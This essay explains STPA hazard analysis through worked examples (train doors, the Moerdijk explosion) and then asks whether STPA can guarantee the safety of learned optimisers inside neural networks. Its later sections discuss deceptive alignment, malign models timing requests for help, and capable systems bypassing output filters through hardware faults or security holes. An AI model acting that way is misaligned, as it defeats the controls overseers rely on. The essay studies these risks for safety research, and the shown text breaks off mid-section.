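# System-Theoretic Process Analysis for AI systems, and whether it can bound internal optimisers

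## How STPA models a system and finds unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which identifies how a system could cause harm so that its designers can prevent it. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the method, and John Thomas, also at MIT, gave its central step a formal structure. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, then identifies when giving or withholding each command would be dangerous. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, reports that STPA is widely used in aviation, defence and car making, but less so in process industries such as chemicals.

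In STPA, a controller can be a pilot, a manager, a thermostat or a piece of software. Engineers have since modelled trained neural networks as controllers too, and contributors to AI alignment forums have claimed that STPA can give guarantees about optimisers that arise inside such a network. How far that claim holds depends on what STPA takes as input and what kind of result it produces.

### Safety as a control problem

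The older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, corrosion weakens the metal, pressure bursts it, and fragments hit someone nearby. Engineers using these methods look for ways to break the chain, such as using a metal that does not corrode or putting a wall between the tank and people. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), one of the most popular of these methods, they consider what would happen if each part of the system failed, and grade each failure by severity and probability. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, rates FMEA as excellent for finding a single part whose failure would bring down the whole system, but weak when an accident is not caused by a failure.

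The arithmetic behind such methods depends on assumptions that the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) spells out. Parts must work independently and behave the same in isolation as they do in the whole. Their interactions must be simple enough to examine two at a time, with no feedback loops. These assumptions were close enough to true for the electromechanical systems of the 1960s, but far from true at the Bhopal chemical plant, where the vent scrubber, flare tower, refrigeration and alarms were all out of action at once. Independent failures would almost never coincide like this, but *An STPA Primer* (Leveson and Thomas, 2013) explains that pressure to save money had weakened all the protections together.

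Software strains the assumptions in a different way, because it does not wear out. It does what its instructions specify, and causes harm when that behaviour is wrong for the situation. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is an example. Its software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected using sensitive sensors in the landing legs. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had included them in the software requirements. The software therefore met its requirements when it registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

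If "failure" also covers missing requirements, the word is no longer useful, because remedies for failure, such as redundancy, don't fix a missing requirement. A second copy of the lander's software would have cut the engines at the same instant as the first.

Leveson works through a larger case, the 2014 explosion at the Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. The plant was restarting after a short maintenance stop, and the operators were warming its reactors with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Everyone involved believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst pellets in the reactors. Past tests had shown this, but the composition of the catalyst had changed over the years and nobody had repeated them. The two did react, and gas began to build up. An automatic protection system then closed the path to the flare, the outlet that burns off waste gas. It was designed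 to keep liquid out of the flare, but closing the path also trapped the gas. The operators had no training in starting up this plant and no display of how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor burst. Leveson points out that no physical safety control had failed until then, although the protection system had made things worse by working exactly as its designers intended.

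Leveson's alternative is a theory of accidents called STAMP, for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. It treats safety as an emergent property, meaning a property of the whole system that can't be found by examining its parts separately. Traffic gridlock is similar, since inspecting a single car won't reveal whether it is about to get stuck. In STAMP, a system stays safe as long as something enforces a set of safety constraints on its behaviour, such as a minimum distance between aircraft or a maximum pressure in a reactor. An accident happens when those constraints are not enforced. The reason can be a broken part, so STAMP includes the older theory as a special case, but it can also be a bad requirement, a misinformed operator or a manager who cut the maintenance budget. STPA is the procedure for applying this theory to a system before anything has gone wrong.

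### The control loop

STPA treats safety as a matter of control, so its natural unit of analysis is the feedback loop. *An STPA Primer* uses the automatic door of a metro train as its example, which has a simple loop.

The controlled process is the door. The controller, here a small computer, sends commands to open, stop opening, close or stop closing the door. STPA calls these commands control actions. The door motor is the actuator, which turns the commands into movement. Sensors send feedback to the controller. They might include a light curtain across the doorway, a force sensor that detects someone pushing the door, speed sensors, detectors for alignment with the platform on either side, and alarms for fire, smoke and toxic gas.

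STPA distinguishes between a controller's process model and its control algorithm. The process model represents the state of the process, such as whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, whether there is an emergency, and whether someone is in the doorway. The control algorithm is the rule that uses this information to choose a command. The two can go wrong separately. A door controller with a good control algorithm will still crush a passenger's arm if its process model wrongly shows the doorway as clear. In a human controller, the process model is called a mental model and the control algorithm may be a written procedure or a habit, but the control loop has the same form.

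Real systems contain many control loops, which STPA arranges in a hierarchy. On a railway, the door controller might take orders from a driver, the driver from an operating company, and the company from a regulator. Controllers higher on the diagram have authority over those below, with commands shown as downward arrows and feedback as upward arrows. The driver is therefore a controller in relation to the door and a controlled process in relation to the company. Two controllers can also share one process, which is dangerous if their commands conflict. In 2002, two aircraft were converging over southern Germany when the ground controller and the automatic collision-avoidance systems on board gave conflicting instructions. Either set of instructions would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it, but one crew followed the ground controller and the other followed its collision-avoidance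 system. Both aircraft descended and collided.

In this kind of diagram, called a control structure, an arrow from driver to door records that a channel for the command exists or will exist. The driver may still not use it, the command may not arrive, or the door may not respond as commanded. Leveson and Thomas stress that control is not the same as obedience, and the purpose of the analysis is to find out how control could fail. The control structure is also not a simulation that one could run, since it often contains people and institutions for which no executable model exists.

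### Losses, hazards and constraints

In the first of STPA's four steps, before modelling any control loops, the analyst and the stakeholders list losses, the outcomes they refuse to accept. For the train door, the obvious loss is death or injury from falling out of the train, being hit by a closing door or being trapped in a burning carriage. Companies also use STPA for losses such as leaked data, failed missions and damaged reputations. The choice of losses affects the rest of the analysis. If nobody lists inconvenience to passengers, the analysis will not report a door that stays shut at a platform on an ordinary day as a problem.

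The analyst derives hazards from the losses. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. This definition excludes conditions the designers cannot control. A nuclear plant's engineers have some control over a release of radioactive material but none over the wind direction, so the release is the hazard and the wind is one of the worst-case conditions. The definition also excludes states the system needs to be in. An aircraft in flight could crash, but flight is not a hazard because the aircraft is built to fly. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards. They also advise against naming components in the hazards or using the word "unsafe", which the list is meant to define.

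The analyst then turns each hazard into a safety constraint by rewriting the condition to avoid as a condition to enforce. The door has three such constraints.

| Hazard | Safety constraint |
|---|---|
| H-1: The doors close on a person in the doorway | The doors must not close on a person in the doorway |
| H-2: The doors open when the train is moving or is not in a station | The doors must stay closed when the train is moving or is not in a station |
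| H-3: Passengers or staff cannot get out in an emergency | Passengers and staff must be able to get out in an emergency |

A second kind of constraint applies when prevention fails. For H-1, it might require the system to detect that the doors have closed on someone and release that person. Neither kind of constraint specifies a solution, because requiring a light curtain, for example, would rule out alternatives that might work better.

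In the second step, the analyst uses the constraints to draw the control structure. Some person or component must be responsible for each constraint. If the door controller is responsible for H-1, its process model must include the doorway, and it needs feedback to keep that part of the model accurate. A design with no doorway sensor is therefore shown to be flawed at this step, before anyone has considered how a sensor might fail.

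### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

The third step goes through the control actions one by one. An unsafe control action (UCA) is one that, in a particular context and under worst-case conditions, leads to a hazard. There are four types:

- The controller does not give the command, and its absence leads to a hazard.
- The controller gives the command, and that leads to a hazard.
- The controller gives a command that could have been safe, but too early, too late or in the wrong order.
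- The controller stops a continuous command too soon or keeps it up too long.

Leveson and Thomas call this list provably complete, and in a narrow sense that is hard to dispute. A controller either gives a command or withholds it, and a command it gives starts at some moment and may have a duration. Other faults are subdivisions of these types. For example, a brake command with too little force, or with more force on one side than the other, belongs to the second type. But the proof covers only the types, and doesn't show that an analyst has thought of every situation that belongs under each one.

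Thomas gave the entries a fixed form. In the *Handbook*, a UCA has five parts: the controller, the type, the control action, the context, and a link to one or more hazards. "The door controller gives the open command while the train is moving [H-2]" has all five. The context matters most. A command that was dangerous in every context would never have entered the design, and "open the doors" is neither safe nor unsafe until someone adds where the train is and what it is doing. The fixed form also makes vague entries easier to spot. A programmer can do little with "the doors open too early", but can put "the doors open while the train is still moving" straight into a specification.

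Filled in for two of the door's commands, the table looks like this. Each entry describes the context, and the hazard follows in brackets.

| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong timing or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | The train stands at a platform and the doors hold a person [H-1]; the train has stopped in an emergency [H-3] | The train is moving [H-2]; the train stands away from a platform and there is no emergency [H-2] | More than X seconds after the train stops in an emergency [H-3] | The doors stop opening too soon in an emergency [H-3] |
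| Close | The doors are still open as the train is about to leave [H-2] | A person is in the doorway [H-1]; people are evacuating the train [H-3] | Before passengers have finished getting on and off [H-1]; after the train has started to move [H-2] | The doors stop before they have fully closed [H-2] |

The entries in the last column, duration, depend on how the designers define the commands. If "stop opening" and "stop closing" are separate commands, the same faults appear in those commands' rows and the duration column stays empty.

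Two rules of STPA surprise engineers who are used to other methods. The first is that the context of a UCA must describe the true state of the world, not what the controller believes. "The controller opens the doors when it wrongly believes the train has stopped" mixes a UCA with one of its causes, which belong in the fourth step. The second is that a safeguard does not cancel a UCA. Even if the driver could always override the door by hand, the UCA stays on the list, because in the worst case the override does not work, and because nobody would deliberately design a controller that needed a safeguard to correct it.

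The analyst can then invert each UCA into a constraint on the controller, just as the hazards were inverted into system-level constraints. For example, the door controller must not give the open command while the train is moving, and must give it within X seconds once the train has stopped in an emergency. These controller constraints divide the system-level constraints among the parts that have to carry them out.

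### Counting the contexts

In the early years of STPA, the people filling in such tables relied on experts to notice what was missing. Thomas replaced part of this reliance with enumeration. His procedure, which he describes in *An STPA Primer*, lists a few possible values for each fact about the world that bears on the hazards, then goes through every combination.

The context depends on whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, and whether the train is at a platform, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. In each context, the controller can give or withhold each of two commands, open and close, so the analyst has 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 rows to judge, even without considering timing. The eight contexts for "open" reduce to five lines because the train's position makes no difference in some of them. The last column assumes that the doorway is clear.

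| Motion | Emergency | Position | Contexts covered | Hazard if given | Hazard if given late | Hazard if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Either | 2 | H-2 | H-2 | None |
| Moving | Yes | Either | 2 | H-2 | H-2 | None |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | 2 | None | H-3 | H-3 |
| Stopped | No | Away from platform | 1 | H-2 | H-2 | None |
| Stopped | No | At platform | 1 | None | None | None |

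The procedure generates the rows mechanically, but someone still has to make the judgements in the right-hand column, and two of Thomas's are less obvious than they look. When there is a fire on a moving train, he counts opening the doors as hazardous and keeping them shut as acceptable, although H-3 describes passengers being unable to get out of a burning carriage. When there is a fire on a train stopped in a tunnel, he counts opening the doors as safe, although H-2 as written forbids it outside a station. Both choices are sensible, but neither follows from the definitions. Thomas flags the first as a conflict that the door controller cannot settle alone, and suggests changing the train's design so that passengers can escape into the next carriage while another controller applies the brakes. Enumeration is worthwhile when it exposes a conflict like this early in the design, even though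 it cannot resolve it.

The number of contexts grows quickly with the number of variables. If n variables each take k values, there are kⁿ contexts. If they take different numbers of values, the total is the product of those numbers. Three variables are too few for the door, since H-1 also depends on whether anyone is in the doorway. Adding that variable doubles the contexts to 16 and the rows to 64. If the analyst replaces "moving", "emergency" and the other variables with ten lower-level sensor readings that each take two values, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 contexts. If each reading takes three values, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

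Tables of that size are impractical to read, and Thomas offers several ways to avoid doing so. The simplest is to use abstract values. "Emergency" can stand for anything that requires evacuation, and a speedometer's readings can be reduced to "moving" and "stopped", because only that distinction affects the hazard. The values must still cover every case, so "open" and "closed" are not enough for a door that can be half open. For larger tables, the analyst can write a few general rules, such as that opening the doors of a moving train always leads to H-2. Software can then fill in the rows and report any that no rule covers or on which two rules conflict. Analysts have produced tables of several hundred rows this way.

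The table grows with the number of facts about the world that bear on a hazard, not with the controller's complexity. A door controller made of three relays has the same eight contexts as one made of a million learned parameters, provided the analyst has picked the right variables. However, a controller that has to behave differently in two contexts must have some way to tell them apart, so every variable in the table has to appear in some form in its process model.

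### Loss scenarios

The fourth step of STPA is to work out why the UCAs in the table might occur. These explanations are called loss scenarios, and they fall into two groups.

In the first family, the controller itself issues an unsafe command or withholds a necessary one. Suppose the door closes on a passenger. The computer may have broken down, or another controller may have sent it a bad command. Its algorithm may have been wrong from the start, or become wrong as the trains or the timetable changed. Its process model may also wrongly show the doorway as clear, in which case the analyst has to trace the error to its source. Perhaps the light curtain is broken, its signal arrives late, or the designers never provided a doorway sensor. The controller can also misinterpret a correct signal. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, an aircraft's anti-skid system can momentarily bring the measured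 wheel speed to zero during a skid. An automatic brake controller may take this to mean that the aircraft has stopped, and withhold the brakes while the aircraft is still rolling down the runway.

In the second family, the controller does everything right but the command does not take effect. The wire to the door motor is broken, the motor jams, or the door drifts open without a command. To cover security, analysts also ask whether an adversary could cause the scenarios in either family, for example by feeding the brake controller a false wheel speed.

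For a long time this step had the least guidance. *An STPA Primer* acknowledges that it needs the most thought and experience, and that analysts sometimes stopped before reaching it, even though finding causes is the main reason for doing a hazard analysis. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a fixed structure for scenarios, similar to the one he gave UCAs, to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers see where the gaps are. According to MIT STAMP Workshop's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025), a cross-industry standard now sets objectives, activities and required documents for every sub-step, and practitioners are expected to keep up with improvements such as Thomas's new scenarios.

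The search for causes could go on forever, so STPA lets the analyst stop as soon as an effective remedy is in sight. Another of the primer's examples is a radiation therapy machine whose operator might switch on the beam before the patient is in position. This could happen for many reasons, such as a slow transfer or a technician forgetting to pass on a message. One remedy is to give the operator a direct view of the patient, which improves the operator's process model but leaves the decision with the operator. Another is a physical interlock that keeps the beam off unless the treatment table is where the plan requires it to be. The interlock works whatever the operator believes or intends, so much of the inquiry into the operator's reasons becomes unnecessary. It is a bound on actions, meaning a guarantee that a certain command never takes effect, whatever the aims of the component issuing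 it. The guarantee holds only if the interlock reads the table's position correctly and nobody can bypass it. It also covers only the action that the interlock blocks, so it does not prevent the beam from staying off when the patient needs treatment.

### What an analysis delivers

STPA produces a set of constraints on the whole system and on each controller, along with scenarios in which those constraints could be violated. Each scenario is linked to a UCA, each UCA to a hazard and each hazard to a loss, so when a design changes, the team can find which parts of the analysis to redo. Designers can use the results to write requirements, choose an architecture, plan tests or pick warning signs to monitor during operation. Leveson and her colleagues report that STPA finds more causes of accidents than the older methods.

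STPA deliberately does not produce a probability. *An STPA Primer* argues that the only way to calculate the chance of an accident in a complex system is to leave out causes with no known frequency, such as a mistaken requirement or a new design without a track record, and that the resulting number can lull people into ignoring flaws. The *Handbook* gives the example of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries, whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in ten million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Without probabilities, analysts can still rank scenarios by the severity of the loss they lead to, but a designer with money for one repair cannot use STPA alone to determine which of two equally severe scenarios is more likely.

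STPA does not produce a proof either. Thomas's enumeration is complete only for the variables the analyst included. *An STPA Primer* accepts that the list of hazards may always have gaps, because no formal model of the entire system exists to check it against. STPA identifies what needs to be guaranteed, but any guarantee has to come from a mechanism that enforces the constraint and evidence that the mechanism works. For example, somebody has to build a mechanism to enforce "The controller must not open the doors while the train is moving". Tests cannot prove that it works, because no number of journeys with closed doors establishes that the doors will never open while the train is moving. The primer therefore calls for other kinds of verification, such as formal analysis, for "must not" requirements.

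### Internal optimisers

An internal optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, is a learned part of a model that searches for actions or outputs that score well on some objective. Training is also a search, which adjusts a network's weights until its outputs do well on a measure the developers chose. The trained network may map inputs to outputs without doing any search of its own. It contains an internal optimiser only if, while running, it compares alternatives and selects among them by some objective, which may differ from the developers' measure. In an STPA diagram, such an optimiser would be part of a controller's control algorithm.

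## The claim that STPA can guarantee the optimisers inside a trained network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the standard account of internal optimisers. It defines an optimiser by the algorithm it runs, whatever result it achieves. The system must search for solutions, guided by an objective that it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the search for a way to do so was carried out by its designer. Similarly, training shapes image classifiers to make few errors, but they generally do not optimise anything while they run.

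Hubinger and colleagues use "base objective" for the developers' measure by which training selects a network, and "mesa-objective" for the criterion of any search the network itself runs. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores on the training examples, and no programmer writes it. After training, the choices of a network that runs a search depend on the mesa-objective and no longer on the base objective.

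Their example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An agent whose internal search gives 1 for reaching anything red earns the same reward in these mazes as one that searches for doors, so training on that reward doesn't favour either. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may still go to the doors, which would make it "robustly aligned", it may get lost, or it may navigate expertly to the red objects, which Hubinger and colleagues call pseudo-alignment. This is more dangerous than getting lost, because the agent is skilfully pursuing the wrong objective. In the extreme case, deceptive alignment, a capable optimiser with the wrong objective learns to behave during training as if it had the right one.

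In general, training scores a whole network by its weights, while a search inside the network scores plans or moves. The two objectives look easy to compare in the doors example because there both score where the agent ends up. Measuring how far apart they are in general requires a way to translate one into the other, and there is no obvious method for doing so.

Hubinger and colleagues describe the conditions under which training produces an optimiser as very poorly understood. They assume that a system that searches will pursue a coherent objective, but acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this. In 2019 they were certain that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, but left open whether future systems would.

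### Planning that nobody programmed

Researchers have since found networks that appear to have learned to plan. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid and one bad push can make the level impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent with no built-in planning procedure. The researchers decoded two concepts for every square of the board from the agent's internal memory, and together these formed a plan for the level. They could read such a plan at each layer of the network, and in some cases the first layer already held a complete solution. Some decoded plans contained mistakes, which the researchers suspect are intermediate steps in the agent's planning. They describe the evidence as suggestive of search. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025)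 describes the mechanism in a Sokoban network, in which channels hold paths and kernels, the network's small filters, extend plans.

Studies of chess networks have found similar results. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work by Jenner and colleagues, who found representations of the best moves up to three ply ahead in the chess network Leela Chess Zero (a ply is one move by one player). *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends that analysis to longer plans and to alternative moves.

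The evidence in that review is thinner for language models. Researchers trained a probe, a simple model that reads a network's internal activity, to predict what GPT-2 would output four tokens later. The probe worked only at some layers. Researchers who repeated the experiment across model sizes found little signal in small models and a modest one in larger models. In all these experiments, the researchers chose in advance how far ahead to look, so a failed probe gives little evidence about plans of another length or form. The review also concludes that the chess and Sokoban findings are specific to their tasks and limited to a fixed horizon.

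This work makes the first half of the argument by Hubinger and colleagues considerably less hypothetical, since training alone seems able to produce something like search. The second half is about objectives, and the game studies are mostly about plans. A researcher who can read from the network that it will push a box left still doesn't know what score it used to choose that push. The objective is easy to guess in Sokoban because the puzzle has only one, but the same guess would fail in the mazes with red doors, where an agent seeking doors and an agent seeking red things would have identical plans.

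### The forum proposal

A post on an AI alignment forum, written when companies were preparing training runs on Nvidia's H100 chips, proposed using STPA to make the optimisers inside a trained network safe. It treats STPA's controllers as small optimisers nested inside a larger system, and says the method provides "verifiable guarantees" about their quality. The author is open that the idea is speculative, grants that its chance of success may be vanishingly small, and asks only that a few people in the field look into it.

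The plan depends on three technical assumptions. The first is that developers can restrict a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, until its internals match an STPA control diagram one to one. The second is that the restrictions can enforce a hierarchy in which some parts of the network have authority over others. The third is that mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network compute, will be good enough for engineers to read and edit the parts that correspond to the diagram's main components.

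The rest of the plan concerns how the restricted architecture might spread commercially, and has no bearing on whether it would be safe. If the large AI companies all adopted the architecture, chip makers would build specialised hardware around it, and rival designs would become too expensive to train. The chips might also have a basic controller, "Layer 0", wired into them.

The author's most concrete suggestion concerns the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token. Each component of the network reads from this list and adds its result to it. The author suggests dividing the list into sections for feedback, for modelling that feedback, for working out an action and for the action itself, and then limiting which sections each component can read or write. Some sections would be off limits to components lower in a chain of command. In symbols, if x is the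 list, a component i changes it as follows:

x → x + Wᵢ fᵢ(Rᵢ x)

The function fᵢ is what the component has learned. Rᵢ and Wᵢ are fixed masks of ones and zeros that determine what it can read and write. If Wᵢ has zeros throughout the action section, component i cannot write an action, whatever training has done to fᵢ. An engineer could check this from the masks without understanding the component. However, many transformers rescale the whole list before each component reads it, and the scaling factor depends on every section, so it can leak information about sections the component is not supposed to read. To prevent this, the designers would have to rescale the sections separately.

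The partition would therefore give a real but narrow guarantee, because the masks limit what each component can write but not what it can influence. Suppose component A can write only feedback, and component B reads that feedback and writes actions. A can still steer B through what it reports. STPA's loss scenarios include this problem, as a controller acting on a false process model. The masks also do not determine what each section represents. The designer labels one section "feedback modelling", but training will store there whatever improves the network's score, which could include half of a plan. A large enough section could contain an entire search.

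The direction of information flow in a transformer also poses a difficulty. When the model processes a token, information passes from earlier layers to later ones, so a later layer can't send a command to an earlier layer and receive feedback from it during the same pass. The loop closes only when the model produces a token and reads it back. The author anticipated this and wrote that some form of recurrence, in which a network feeds its own state back into itself, might have to return to the architecture. The Sokoban networks are recurrent, which may make them better candidates for a control diagram than most language models.

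The author saw the plan's dependence on interpretability as its weak point. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a problem known as polysemanticity, and the author doubted researchers would overcome such obstacles in time. The post suggests starting with a toy model whose internals can be mapped onto an STPA diagram, but does not supply one.

If someone did build a perfect map of the network's internals, an analyst could go through the internal commands one by one and find, for example, that component B must not write "go" while a person is in the doorway. That requirement would be useful, but somebody would still have to show that B meets it for every input the network could receive, and STPA contains no method for doing this. The forum proposal credits STPA with supplying the guarantee, although the analyst would need the map, the hierarchy and the ability to edit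 the network before starting.

### Whether a network has a hierarchy to analyse

An alignment researcher who summarised Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* had already raised a more basic objection. The reviewer thought her ideas could help society manage AI, for example through rules requiring AI systems to report potentially important new technologies to a committee. They seemed less useful for making an AI system try to do what its operator wants. That work often concerns a single neural network, which is fairly unitary, so the hierarchy that systems theory relies on does not really apply. The reviewer granted that networks have some hierarchy. For example, early layers in an image classifier detect edges and later ones detect dogs' faces. But researchers had no language for describing such hierarchies in advanced systems, and no algorithms for controlling the layers in between.

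One reply is that interpretability may supply the language, and the Sokoban results give this some support. The words "path", "plan" and "extension" describe what happens inside one network at a level a person can follow. An analyst could use them to sketch part of a control loop, in which the agent observes the board, holds a plan in its memory and chooses a move.

The sketch would still lack a hierarchy in STPA's sense. Leveson's diagrams show a hierarchy of authority, in which each level commands the one below and is responsible for keeping it within limits. Edge detectors and dog-face detectors form a hierarchy of abstraction, because the edge detectors supply information to the face detectors but receive no commands from them. The Sokoban agent's layers each contain a version of the plan, which looks more like a series of drafts than a manager with subordinates. Engineers have applied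 STPA to the individual layers of a network for emergency braking, so it is possible to draw such a diagram, but its arrows may not stand for commands.

Probing is also incomplete, because a probe finds only what its designer trained it to find. This matters little for a puzzle-playing agent, where the question is whether a plan exists at all. But a guarantee requires showing that nothing beyond what the probe found affects the network's choice of action. Finding one planner does not rule out a second, or a separately learned habit that sometimes overrides the first.

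Other work on STPA and AI deals less directly with what happens inside a network. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, examines the method as a way for AI companies to identify hazards more systematically in their safety frameworks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) focuses on one simple type of control system in operation. It leaves three kinds of system for later work: those with several AI agents, those that modify their own training or architecture, and those with no single controller. A network full of nested optimisers might well belong to the last kind.

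### Safe parts and safe wholes

Another argument from the alignment forums holds that interpretability would not be enough even if it delivered a network made of parts that people could read. A person can understand every piece and connection, from the transistors and the processor they form to the programming language that runs on it and the code that trains a network, and still not know what goes on inside the trained network. Goals can be just as hard to find in the parts. Any goal-directed AI that runs on a computer is made of transistors, which have no goals, and someone who watched each logic gate in a malicious program would see nothing suspicious.

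The argument is aimed at plans to hire thousands of researchers who would each interpret one small circuit. As the number of pieces grows, more of the problem lies in putting them back together. One reply is that engineers already do this with chip factories, which have billions of components, and the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code. People collectively understand how these systems work. On this view, the remaining work is a very large engineering project. But a sceptic in the same discussion answered that such understanding falls short of solid guarantees, and the history of software faults gives little reason to disagree.

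Leveson would accept the premise, since she treats safety as an emergent property. Each set of instructions in the collision over southern Germany was safe by itself. Similarly, proving that each optimiser in a network is safe on its own would not prove that the network is safe. The forum proposal partly addresses this by calling for optimisers that are safe in their interactions. The masks on the residual stream restrict interactions, but only by limiting which components can write to which parts of the stream.

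Very capable parts may be an exception. If each part had good aims and could predict what all the others would do, each could choose its actions so that the whole stayed safe. Small circuits in a network cannot make such predictions, and neither can most people in large organisations. This is the argument's basis for doubting that combining many well-meaning but limited agents will produce a well-meaning whole.

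### Controllers and optimisers

A controller need not be an optimiser, though the proposal treats the two terms as synonyms. A thermostat is a controller in every STPA sense, because it regulates a process, has a sensor and issues commands, but it doesn't search for anything. The train-door controller could also work without search, using just three relays. Even the bottle cap enforces a constraint, that the water must stay in the bottle, without optimising anything.

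The differences matter most in what the analyst knows at the start.

| | Train-door controller | Optimiser inside a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A computer with known inputs and outputs | Unknown until researchers locate it among the weights |
| Responsibility | The designers assign it | No one assigns it; training scores the output of the whole network |
| Commands | Open, stop opening, close, stop closing | Internal signals with no agreed list |
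| Rule for choosing | Written down, or at least specified | Whatever did well in training |

STPA starts from the kind of information in the middle column. For an internal optimiser, the analyst would first have to discover all of this information, and would have no independent specification to check it against.

A forum comment making the same equation also treats feedback as an internal loss function, the score that training is meant to reduce, but these are different too. A train's speed sensor measures how fast the train is moving, while whether that speed is good depends on the objective of whoever reads the sensor. Treating feedback and loss as the same thing hides the possibility that an optimiser has perfectly accurate feedback and the wrong aim.

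Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimiser" to mean a whole neural network that runs a search, and they warn against taking it to mean a subsystem or smaller agent inside the network. The idea of optimisers nested within optimisers is therefore an extra assumption, although the word is now also used for learned parts of a network.

If the optimiser is the whole network, STPA has less difficulty. The analyst can draw the network as one controller, whose boundary and outputs are known, without modelling its internals. The learned objective then appears in the fourth step as one possible cause of an unsafe control action. Suppose the maze agent drives a delivery robot, and some of the red objects in the building are fuel tanks. "The controller gives the drive command while a fuel tank is directly ahead" is an unsafe control action. In one loss scenario, the camera misses the tank. In another,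 the camera sees the tank and the robot drives into it because it has learned to seek red things. A better camera would fix the first problem and make the second worse. STPA helps the analyst think of both scenarios, but cannot determine which applies to this robot.

### Attempts to rule out misaligned optimisers

A guarantee about objectives would need an argument that training cannot produce a misaligned optimiser, or almost never does. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (Demski, 2021) describes the lack of such an argument as the core of the problem. Demski argues that a rich space of possible models contains some malign optimisers, even if they are rare. A powerful training process keeps only the models that score very well, and some malign ones do, so there is some chance of getting one. Refuting particular stories about how this might happen, such as the comparison with evolution,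 does not provide the missing guarantee, and Demski thinks other researchers spend too much effort on it.

The natural first attempt is to favour simple models. A malign optimiser has to represent a goal and a way of planning as well as predict the world, so it should need a longer description than a model that only predicts. Demski sees several problems with this argument. If the data is full of agents with goals, as human text is, a good predictor already has to describe goals and planning, so they add nothing to the length of the optimiser's description. It may also be possible to turn any harmless model into a treacherous one by inserting a short piece of code, in which case the two would always be close in length.

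A second attempt is to favour fast models, on the theory that searching takes time. But clever algorithms need far fewer steps than a lookup table, which needs an entry for every possible input and so grows exponentially with the size of the input. Much of AI research consists of finding such algorithms. A preference for small circuits would therefore often select a sophisticated algorithm over a table.

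Levin complexity combines the two measures. For a program l bits long with running time t, the total is l + log₂ t, so doubling the running time adds as much as one more bit of length. Storing n bits of answers adds n to the total. Computing them instead adds about log₂ t, plus the length of the code that does it. Leaving that code aside, computing adds less than storing whenever t is less than 2ⁿ, which allows a great deal of searching. Even if the designers penalised time more heavily, no limit that allows useful work would exclude something similar to a human brain. A brain uses roughly the same maximum processing power for each successive output, so its running time grows only in proportion to its output. A model could also spread a harmful computation thinly over a long deployment.

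A different approach accepts that some models may be malign and limits what they can do. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Cohen, 2021) describes a system that learns by imitating a demonstrator, keeps several plausible models, and asks for help when they disagree about probabilities. Demski discusses a general version with, for example, a hundred models. If at least one of them is harmless and always at least as accurate as the others, a malign model can never determine the output by itself. It can only agree with the harmless model or disagree and force a request for help.

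Demski objects to the method on several grounds. It needs a hundred times as much computation, and more if good models are rare. A hundred training runs of the same method will probably share the same flaws, so they are not a hundred independent chances. The harmless model also has to be so good that no rival ever makes a luckier guess, a demanding requirement for any model of the real world. Requests for help become rarer over time, but there is no practical limit on how long the system might take to settle on the right model, so it could need help at any point.

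His most serious objection is that malign models still control when the system asks for help. A self-driving car might ask at the moment it needs to swerve. An STPA analyst would class this as an unsafe control action because a necessary command is withheld. Cohen's construction restricts which outputs can get through, but it doesn't stop the system from withholding a command. A hazard analysis that treats the request for help as a command would be a sensible addition to the proof, although it wouldn't reveal the models' objectives.

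### Three kinds of bound

The word "guarantee" means different things in these proposals. To compare them, let s be the true state of the world, U(s) the set of commands that are unsafe in that state, and π the component that chooses a command π(s). Doing nothing counts as a command.

A bound on actions requires a mechanism F between the component and the process it controls, such that

F(s, π(s)) is never in U(s), for every s and every π.

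Because the bound holds for every π, it does not depend on the component's aims. The radiation machine's interlock provides this kind of bound on switching on the beam, and a filter that checks a neural network's outputs before they take effect provides one on those outputs. For the delivery robot, F could be a separate circuit that cuts the motor near a fuel tank. The bound holds only if F reads the state correctly, the analyst has listed the unsafe commands, and the component cannot bypass F. The last condition is hard to meet for a capable system. Demski is also concerned about models that learn to exploit hardware faults or security holes, and so act through channels missing from every diagram. Every state the system can reach must also have at least one safe command. The train-door controller may have none when a fire breaks out on a moving train, in which case filtering its commands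 cannot help.

A bound on behaviour concerns one particular component and one set of conditions:

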